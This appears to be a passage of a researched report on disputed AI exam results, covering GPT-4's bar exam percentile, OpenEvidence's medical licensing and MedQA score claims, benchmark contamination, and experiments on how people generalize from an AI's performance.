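Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion when an earlier version of his paper came out in May 2023. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure and that it was conservative. They said they had discarded high grades for GPT-4's essays and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when law students may have been better prepared. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

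Neither reason addresses the main criticism, that they used a February chart. If they discarded high essay grades, GPT-4 may have deserved a score above 297, but 297 would still not be at the 90th percentile in July. If the pandemic left candidates weaker, GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher against them, but the two professors offered only anecdotal evidence that it did.

The two professors also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. They give no percentile for the whole exam in the main text of that version, and they cite Martínez. They conclude that GPT-4 passed by a clear margin, which they can defend.

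### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to the exam results before anyone disputed the percentile. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that OpenAI may have tested the model on questions from its training data, and that professional exams are a bad way to compare people with AI even if it didn't. For the bar exam, the first objection is much weaker than the second.

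Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence of contamination from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different points in 2021 and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. It could also produce a link to the contest where a problem had appeared when given only the problem's title. These results are strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized programming problems. Memorization did not inflate the Codeforces result that OpenAI reported, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which the model did very badly.

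Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that the bar exam GPT-4 took was probably new, but this was true of only the essays and performance tests, which dated from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended. The multiple-choice questions were older, and copies could have reached the internet even though NCBE charges for them.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions appeared in GPT-4's training data. It removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. If any string turned up, it counted the question as contaminated. By this test, 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test, were contaminated, and none of the bar exam questions were. *Caveat Lector*, a 2024 paper on language models in legal practice, states that OpenAI did not document whether it checked the bar exam. That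 is a mistake, since the result is in an appendix to the technical report.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers. OpenAI admitted that small differences in wording could hide a match. It also did not check the much smaller set of data that it used to refine the model after the main training. One of its entries for the bar exam gives 400 as the number of questions, but 400 is the maximum score.

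Still, the check should have caught word-for-word copies, and it found many in other exams. GPT-4 didn't clearly benefit from those. On the LSAT, it got 64% of the contaminated multiple-choice questions right and 84% of the others. GPT-4 therefore probably didn't pass the bar exam by reciting leaked answers. Martínez's replication adds no evidence on this point because he used the same multiple-choice questions.

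Narayanan and Kapoor also made a broader version of the argument, which no search for matching text could rule out. Bar exam questions resemble one another much more than they resemble legal work, so a model that has read thousands of them may do well on new ones through shallow familiarity. This is plausible, although human candidates also prepare with courses and books full of past questions, and nobody calls that contamination. Unlike the model, however, those candidates have usually been to law school.

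### Exam questions and a lawyer's job

The second objection would apply even to an uncontaminated score. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They argued that the bar exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which is hard for people to acquire but easy for a language model, and too little to practical skills. A model might therefore pass mainly because it has learned the material, but fail on a client's problem that is unlike anything in its training data.

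The exam results give this some support. GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice half than on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do. Martínez estimates that, among people who passed the exam, it outscored 69% on multiple choice but only 15% on writing.

The performance tests, however, suggest that GPT-4 was doing more than recalling rules. Their case files come from a fictional jurisdiction whose rules may conflict with real ones, so remembered law can mislead. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these tests than on the essays and were surprised when it did about equally well. The evidence is not strong, because the same two authors graded both parts.

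Narayanan and Kapoor went too far when they called such comparisons "meaningless for bots". GPT-3.5 scored 213 on the same exam with the same graders, and the gap between that and GPT-4's score is too large to be explained by grading. The exam evidently measured something that GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor. The score doesn't show how much of that improvement carries over to legal practice. As Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, finding that out requires testing models on the tasks that professionals do, and researchers have since run such tests on legal work.

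### How far the figure and the correction spread

The 90th-percentile figure reached lawyers within days through the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, which repeated the researchers' wording in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Forbes ran the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", although people trying to pass the bar are not yet lawyers. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went further in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from the day after the launch, which said the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The paper did not compare GPT-4 with humans on legal tasks outside the exam.

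Even NCBE, which writes the exam, repeated the 90th percentile figure in its magazine. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, Oranje (2023), the head of its assessment programs, attributed the figure to the multiple-choice part alone. He was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score, since he expected a system with access to so much legal expertise to know the answers. He mentioned Martínez's paper only in an endnote.

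The correction got a fair amount of attention too, especially after a journal published it in March 2024. The New York State Bar Association had Martínez speak at a course for lawyers. Tech Brew covered the paper in *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024), and Live Science covered it for a general audience in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Some later papers report both the original claim and the correction. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of smaller models on bar exam questions, follows the claim with Martínez's percentiles for July candidates and qualified attorneys.

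Others still cite only the original. In July 2026, Hwang, Lee and Alam wrote in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam at about the 90th percentile of human test takers. They cited Katz and colleagues and did not mention the dispute in that passage. They used the result, along with similar ones from medicine, to argue that a strong score on a professional exam is "meaningful evidence of domain expertise rather than superficial pattern matching".

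Their own experiment is more careful than that sentence. They tested a model on 14 past papers of an exam in nuclear engineering fundamentals and counted a paper as passed only if the model reached the regulator's 80% mark, without rounding up. The best version passed eight. They also limited their claims to general knowledge, because reactor operators must also pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test. Their results don't depend on how GPT-4 ranked against law graduates, but readers in another field will now see the old percentile without the correction.

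## OpenEvidence and the US medical licensing exam, 2023 to 2026

OpenEvidence is an American company that makes an AI search engine and chatbot for doctors. It has announced a record score on medical licensing questions three times: over 90% in July 2023, 100% in August 2025, and 100% on a different set of questions in September 2026. A few months before the third announcement, an academic team reported that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence on such questions, and the company demanded a retraction.

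### The scores it competed with

In late 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT scored at or near the 60% needed to pass the USMLE, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted for medicine, scored about 86% in 2023.

These two scores came from different tests. Researchers gave ChatGPT the official sample exam available on the USMLE website, and Google used the MedQA benchmark.

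### "Above 90%" in July 2023

On 14 July 2023, OpenEvidence (2023) announced in a press release that its system was the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE. It reported earlier scores of 59% for ChatGPT and 86% for Med-PaLM 2.

OpenEvidence (2023) explained on its website that the test was the 2022 sample exam. The company took the questions from the spreadsheets of the researchers who had tested ChatGPT and corrected one recording error. Like those researchers, it left out every question with an image, so the test had 325 questions: 94 from Step 1, 109 from Step 2 and 122 from Step 3. It had none of the case simulations that make up part of the real Step 3.

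OpenEvidence also said its system made 77% fewer errors than ChatGPT, 31% fewer than Med-PaLM 2 and 24% fewer than GPT-4. To get such a figure, divide one system's error rate by the other's and subtract the result from 1. The company didn't announce an exact score, but the 77% implies one. ChatGPT got 41% of the questions wrong, and 23% of 41 is 9.4, so OpenEvidence's system got about 9.4% wrong and 90.6% right. The comparisons then work out as follows:

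- ChatGPT: 1 − 9.4/41 = 0.77, or 77% fewer errors for a lead of 31.6 points
- Med-PaLM 2: 1 − 9.4/14 = 0.33, or 33% fewer errors for a lead of 4.6 points

The company's figure for Med-PaLM 2 was 31%, presumably because it used unrounded scores. Either way, a lead of less than five points means about a third fewer errors. Adding the same 4.6 points to ChatGPT's score would have removed only 11% of its errors. A given lead produces a larger percentage reduction in errors when both systems score closer to 100%.

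Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, defended the comparison by saying that errors in medicine have a disproportionate effect. That is a fair reason to count errors instead of right answers if a system that makes a third fewer errors on the exam also makes about a third fewer with patients, but nobody had shown that it does. Nadler nevertheless said that each additional correct answer corresponded to knowledge that "could translate into life or death for a patient".

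OpenEvidence's lead over GPT-4 was also small enough to be due to chance. If OpenEvidence made 24% fewer errors, GPT-4 scored about 88%, or around ten fewer correct answers. With 325 questions, the 95% confidence interval for OpenEvidence's score runs from about 87% to 94%, which includes GPT-4's estimated score.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 has a worse problem. OpenEvidence put "31% fewer errors" at the top of its website post, but wrote in the same post that it was "unable to directly compare" the two systems because Google had reported results only on MedQA. It described MedQA as practice questions scraped from elsewhere, mostly with four answer options, while the official samples tend to have five. It added that about half appeared to be Step 1 questions and that some topics might be overrepresented. OpenEvidence concluded that further analysis was needed to learn how a MedQA score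 relates to a true USMLE score.

The trade press repeated the ranking, though Roger (2023) mentioned in *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam* that the company had used a sample exam.

### A perfect score in August 2025

By 2025 several systems were scoring close to the maximum. Pathway Medical, a competitor, claimed 96%, and researchers at the University at Buffalo reported 95.1% on Step 3 for their own tool. On 15 August OpenEvidence (2025) announced "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE, again claiming a first for AI in history. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation.

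The company published much less about its method this time. Its press release doesn't give the number of questions, a list of exclusions, or the number of times the system took the test. It links to the AI's explanations of every question on "an official" USMLE, which was presumably a published sample again.

The best clue to the number of questions comes from Trust AI, which makes a clinical assistant for dentists. In December 2025 it claimed 100% on what it called "the same 324-question benchmark" (Trust AI's *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025)). If that is right, OpenEvidence may have reused its 325 questions from 2023 with one removed. However, Trust AI is a weak source on another company's test, and it described the questions as the most difficult on the exam, which doesn't fit a sample exam.

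One wrong answer is enough to rule out a perfect score, and answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. A system with a perfect score has either matched any mistakes in the key or been graded after someone corrected the key or dropped the disputed questions. OpenEvidence didn't explain in the release how it had handled the key. GPT-5's 97% would be about ten wrong answers out of 324, so decisions about a few disputed questions could have noticeably changed the gap between the two scores.

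Contamination is another possibility. If the company did use the 2022 sample, the questions had been public for three years, and both its own system and GPT-5 could have been trained on them.

No independent group seems to have reproduced the result. Supreet Deshpande, chief executive of SynthioLabs, which also sells AI for health care, described an attempt to match it. According to Deshpande, in *The Real Story Behind OpenEvidence’s “100% on USMLE”*, the SynthioLabs team ran its own system more than fifty times and got one perfect score. A system can do that without being perfect. If it gets each of 324 questions right 98.8% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect run is

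0.988³²⁴ ≈ 0.02, or one in fifty.

Deshpande's team then asked OpenEvidence one of the exam questions, and it answered incorrectly. This is some evidence against the claim of 100%, but Deshpande has a commercial interest and doesn't identify the question, and the public product may not have been the system tested on the exam. The wrong answer still shows why such a claim should come with the number of attempts.

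Nadler conceded to Fierce Healthcare that a USMLE score was not the best way to evaluate OpenEvidence in a clinical context. He called the result "just strictly applicable" to helping future doctors prepare for the exam and understand the answers. The press release partly reflects this view. Most of it is about free tools for medical students, and it has nothing like the "life or death" language of 2023. But in the sentence before the perfect score, it mentions that over 40% of American doctors use OpenEvidence for decisions about care. It leaves out the founder's view that the score wasn't a good guide to that use, which readers would have had to find in the interview.

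Trust AI drew a much bolder conclusion from its own 100% score. It acknowledged that the exam tests medical, not dental, knowledge, but said the result confirmed that dentists were working with AI that met "the highest standards in all of healthcare".

### The NYU Langone comparison

In January 2026, OpenEvidence announced a $250 million funding round that valued it at $12 billion, and claimed to provide the "most accurate medical answers of any system in the world". On 12 June, the journal Nature Medicine published a study that contradicted the claim. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. UpToDate Expert AI is an AI version of a reference work that many hospitals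 use.

The researchers used 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for grading answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
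| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, the gap between Claude and OpenEvidence was three questions out of 500, far too small to rank them. Gemini's lead of 39 questions was too large to be due to chance. On HealthBench, all three general models were well ahead of OpenEvidence.

The third test used 100 questions that doctors had asked a language model at work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and three of them rated each answer. The general models again scored higher, both on average and on most individual questions. The two clinical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. The researchers considered the products likely to be safe for routine use but concluded that they were not superior to frontier models.

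### The objections

The study caused an uproar in the industry. A vice president at the health system Kaiser Permanente had never seen a paper get such a reaction from people working on health AI, according to a press digest from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology.

OpenEvidence's first objection was contamination. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a LinkedIn post in which the company said that other models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. The journal's peer reviewers had raised the same concern. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a report in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, quotes an email in which Nadler accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for going ahead anyway.

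Contamination could well have raised the general models' MedQA scores, but it could also have raised OpenEvidence's, since a company that specializes in medical text has the same access to the questions. Contamination also doesn't explain the result on the 100 doctors' questions, which were not a public benchmark.

The company also argued that HealthBench rewards style, citing an example in which its system scored 20% lower because it hadn't used a particular email header. Grading is a weakness of this part of the study. According to Spichak, three AI models graded the benchmark answers, and later work found that some models favour their own answers.

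OpenEvidence correctly pointed out that the doctors' questions were not in the original manuscript, submitted on 1 December 2025. The researchers added them after reviewers objected to the two benchmarks. This is hardly a criticism of the test, because peer review is supposed to produce such improvements. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the test with the doctors' questions the most compelling part of the study. But Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, thought the rating method favoured general models because they write more fluently.

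The company's last objection was to what it called "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing medical AI of their own, and that the paper appeared after it refused. If that is true, readers would have wanted to know, because such an interest could affect which questions and settings researchers choose. It is less likely to have influenced clinicians who didn't know whose answers they were rating. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal required, and he declined to comment further.

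UpToDate's criticism was narrower and harder to answer. It said the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some example questions but not all 100, so outsiders couldn't check whether the questions happened to suit general models.

### A survey with the opposite result

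Later that month a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reported that OpenEvidence was better than the general models. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties without knowing which systems they were comparing.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
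| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of doctors' questions | a hospital-type version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | each answer rated alone | two answers side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Better rated | general models | OpenEvidence |

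The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 percentage points, Claude's and Gemini's were close to zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1. When doctors compared OpenEvidence directly with GPT-5.5, they found OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15% of the time, and called the rest a tie. OpenEvidence's largest advantage was in the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points.

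None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and they chose their statistical analysis in advance. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors between 16 and 21 June, starting four days after the NYU study came out, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. The win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity with the product explains only part of the result.

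The source of the questions may explain more. In both studies, the winning side included the product that doctors had chosen for those questions. Doctors may go to OpenEvidence for a quick citation and to ChatGPT for help thinking through a case. If so, each product would do well on its own users' questions. Feng and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the NYU questions aren't public, so nobody can test it directly.

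It can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence won there too, by 14.1 points for accuracy, although it had trailed badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. Some of the systems were different versions, but both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most obvious remaining difference is the grading, since the NYU study used AI models applying fixed criteria and Feng and colleagues asked specialist doctors which answers they preferred. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the doctors on the best system but ranked the rest differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers.

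The doctors didn't agree strongly with one another either. Corrected for chance, their agreement on accuracy and most other measures was between 0.23 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies show that the ranking can reverse with the choice of questions and graders, so they don't establish which kind of system gives doctors better answers.

### Back to MedQA

In July 2026 a third group, the Stanford and Harvard researchers behind the NOHARM benchmark, published scores for potential harm to patients. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity, a rival of OpenEvidence, came first among the products tested. OpenEvidence (2026) led its press release about the study with a finding about popularity, not safety. Doctors who were free to consult any resource had turned to OpenEvidence more often than to all other outside chatbots combined.

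In September the company announced a new model, Darwin, and again reported exam results. Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly in the company's evaluation, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, which means they missed two, five and six questions. By the method used in 2023, Darwin's result would count as "100% fewer errors". But its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, so the result can't distinguish its accuracy from Claude Fable 5's.

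OpenEvidence's view of MedQA changed with its results. In 2023, when Google had a MedQA score and OpenEvidence didn't report one, OpenEvidence questioned whether the benchmark reflected the real exam. In June 2026, when it scored 89.6% and trailed, it called the use of MedQA academic malpractice because of contamination. Three months later, it promoted a perfect score on the same benchmark, which Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, repeating the company's claim, described as "fully-independent".

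The last two positions would be consistent if only the rivals had seen the questions, because their scores would then be inflated and Darwin's would be more impressive. But OpenEvidence would need to show that Darwin hadn't seen them, and neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reports such a check. In a post about the June dispute, Kucharski had asked whether the company would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrepresentative if its system had done badly in 2025.

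In a blog post for the September announcement, the company cautioned that benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgment. It proposed ultimately judging clinical tools by whether their answers help a doctor make a better decision, and cited Feng and colleagues for this standard.

Few doctors could use Darwin, the model with the perfect score. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Darwin was a research preview for selected partners, while ordinary users got three other new models. As with Babylon's chatbot in 2018, the score came from a version that the public product didn't yet use. The article's headline referred to a benchmark, not to the licensing exam.

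Exam questions also differ from the questions doctors ask. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, summarizes a study in the medical journal JAMA of 271 million questions that American clinicians put to the platform between January 2024 and June 2026. About 33% were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis, while most published evaluations concern diagnosis or USMLE-style questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study didn't measure whether the platform's answers were right. There is still little independent evidence of its accuracy. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of the product, and its accuracy on complex cases varied.

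## Experiments on what people conclude from an AI's results

Many people who read that an AI had passed a bar or medical exam took the result as evidence about legal or medical work. In a typical experiment on such inferences, participants learn how an AI did on one task and then say how well they expect it to do on another. They often assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the AI, which researchers call human projection. Under this assumption, a pass on a difficult exam is strong evidence that the AI can do easier work.

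### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to math problems

The term comes from *Human Learning about AI*, by the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025). They began with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. The assumption is false for this set of problems. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong online. Then they gave every problem to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

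ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone solved, so a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

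| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expected success | 64% | 80% |
| Expected success on the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Expected success on the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Fall in expected success per 10 points of human difficulty | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |

Participants predicted ChatGPT's average performance almost correctly, but they overestimated how well it would do on easy problems and underestimated how well it would do on hard ones.

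As problems got harder, expectations fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, which might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest the reason could also be that people think machines are better at math in general. Among the participants who were most optimistic about other people, expectations for a person fell by 3.5 points per 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

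The experiment also tested how people revise their predictions after seeing a result. Participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and then predicted the original one again. By the study's estimates, a success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For participants predicting a person's performance, these differences were about 16 and 11 points.

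Projection may not explain all of the 13 points. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so success on another hard problem was also more relevant evidence. Relevance can't explain the results for failures, though, because failure on the easy problem had the larger effect.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models would get nearly all of these problems right. The study is therefore a poor guide to which problems are difficult for AI, but its main finding is about people. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI may have no better starting point than how a person would do.

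### What the ability model implies about a bar exam pass

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these results with what they call the ability model, which works like the statistical models that examiners use to score standardized tests. In this model, everyone has a single level of ability in a subject, and every task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

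An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the chances of success are as follows:

| | Strong candidate succeeds | Weak candidate succeeds | Chance of being strong after a success | Chance of being strong after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Hard task | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Failing the easy task is strong evidence that a candidate is weak, because strong candidates almost never fail it. Weak candidates usually succeed too, so success is almost no evidence of strength.

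Human projection enters when people apply this model to an AI and use the wrong difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

imagined difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. With λ = 1, a person judges the AI exactly as they would judge a human candidate.

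Dreyfuss and Raux did not study exam announcements, but their model is easy to apply to one. In the example, a reader who projects fully and learns that an AI has passed the bar exam, which is hard for people, raises the chance that the AI is "strong" from 50% to 80%. Because performance on every task in the example depends on one ability, the reader also expects the AI to succeed more often at all other legal work. The expected success rate rises from 50% to 68% for hard tasks and from about 94% to 97% for easy ones, such as noticing a filing deadline.

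That is reasonable for a law graduate, but for an AI it is reasonable only if the tasks that are easy for lawyers are also easy for the model, and the exam result doesn't show whether they are. The example also suggests that the announcement only partly explains misplaced confidence about easy tasks. The reader already had little doubt that the AI could do them, much as the participants in the experiment expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems.

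### Handing over all of the work

Projection can also affect which tasks people give to an AI. In theory, someone who projects fully will never settle on using the AI for only some tasks. If they see it beat people at one kind of task, they conclude that it is more able than people and must be better at the other kind too.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 60 math problems. Half were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time, and half were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI's success rate was 66% for both. Participants assigned each problem to a person or to the AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they made one larger decision, choosing who would do ten more problems of each type. The expected results were:

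- AI for the high-school problems only: 14.4 right out of 20
- AI for everything: 13.2
- people for everything: 10.1

Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers letter by letter. Another 58 saw it presented as a "black box", described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the AI only the high-school problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

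The difference in full adoption is the more reliable result because it also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, whereas the improvement in the best choice did not. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they reran the experiment with the school levels stated. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which would reduce full adoption even without any change in projection. But the gap was about 20 points after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

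If humanlike presentation does strengthen projection, the wording of an exam announcement could affect what people infer about the AI, as the score does. Babylon's press release described its AI as "sitting the exam for the first time", as if it were a trainee.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a set of answers checked by people, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. When asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

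The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For one group, the useless answers were mistakes that other parents had judged fairly reasonable for a person to make. The other group saw answers that were equally useless but judged less reasonable. Expected performance fell 80% more in the second group than in the first, and trust fell 75% more.

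Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the result for actual use is much weaker evidence than the choice of link.

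However, a later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found no clear sign that people penalize an AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

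More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers expected. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid only about one cent less than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow when there were more errors.

This is evidence against the idea that every silly mistake destroys trust, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found. In their study, a failure on an easy problem lowered the expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Bids also responded only weakly to the number of errors. If the tool kept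 making errors at the rate shown, going from one error in ten to five should have cut the value of using it by about 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants reacted somewhat more to errors on easy problems than to errors on hard ones.

The two experiments also differed in what people could learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an AI with unusual weaknesses as long as they can see what the weaknesses are. People rely on calculators, for example, which are nothing like people but are entirely predictable. Participants in the Anthis experiment saw ten results and a summary, with all the errors at one end of the scale. People who read that a model passed an exam usually see no errors, so they have no pattern to learn from.

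### The human generalization function

School math and diagrams are narrow subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize across 79 kinds of task, including law, business, literature and logic puzzles. They wanted to estimate what they call the human generalization function, written

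b(x | x′, f).

This is the chance that a person gives a model f of answering question x correctly, after seeing its answer to another question x′.

For each example, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, people usually did not change their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, should do little to change how well anyone expects a model to do arithmetic.

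Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages to avoid collecting thousands of examples in which nobody changed their mind. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's minds, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed most people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had about 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the model's answer had been right did so 60% of the time. People's generalizations therefore follow a pattern that a program can learn from the text of the questions.

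By BERT's estimates, people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). They also seem to take difficulty into account. As the ability model predicts, people become little more confident that an AI can answer chemistry questions when it gets a basic question about color right, but somewhat less confident when it gets that question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use their framework to argue that a better model can give worse results once people decide what to use it for. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who tries A will soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and will get no wrong answers. A user who sees B solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects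 and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' actual answers. A right answer scores b, the estimated chance people gave the model of getting that question right. A wrong answer scores α(1 − b), which is higher the more people doubted the model. They divide the total by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers, and each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, α is 99.

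| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

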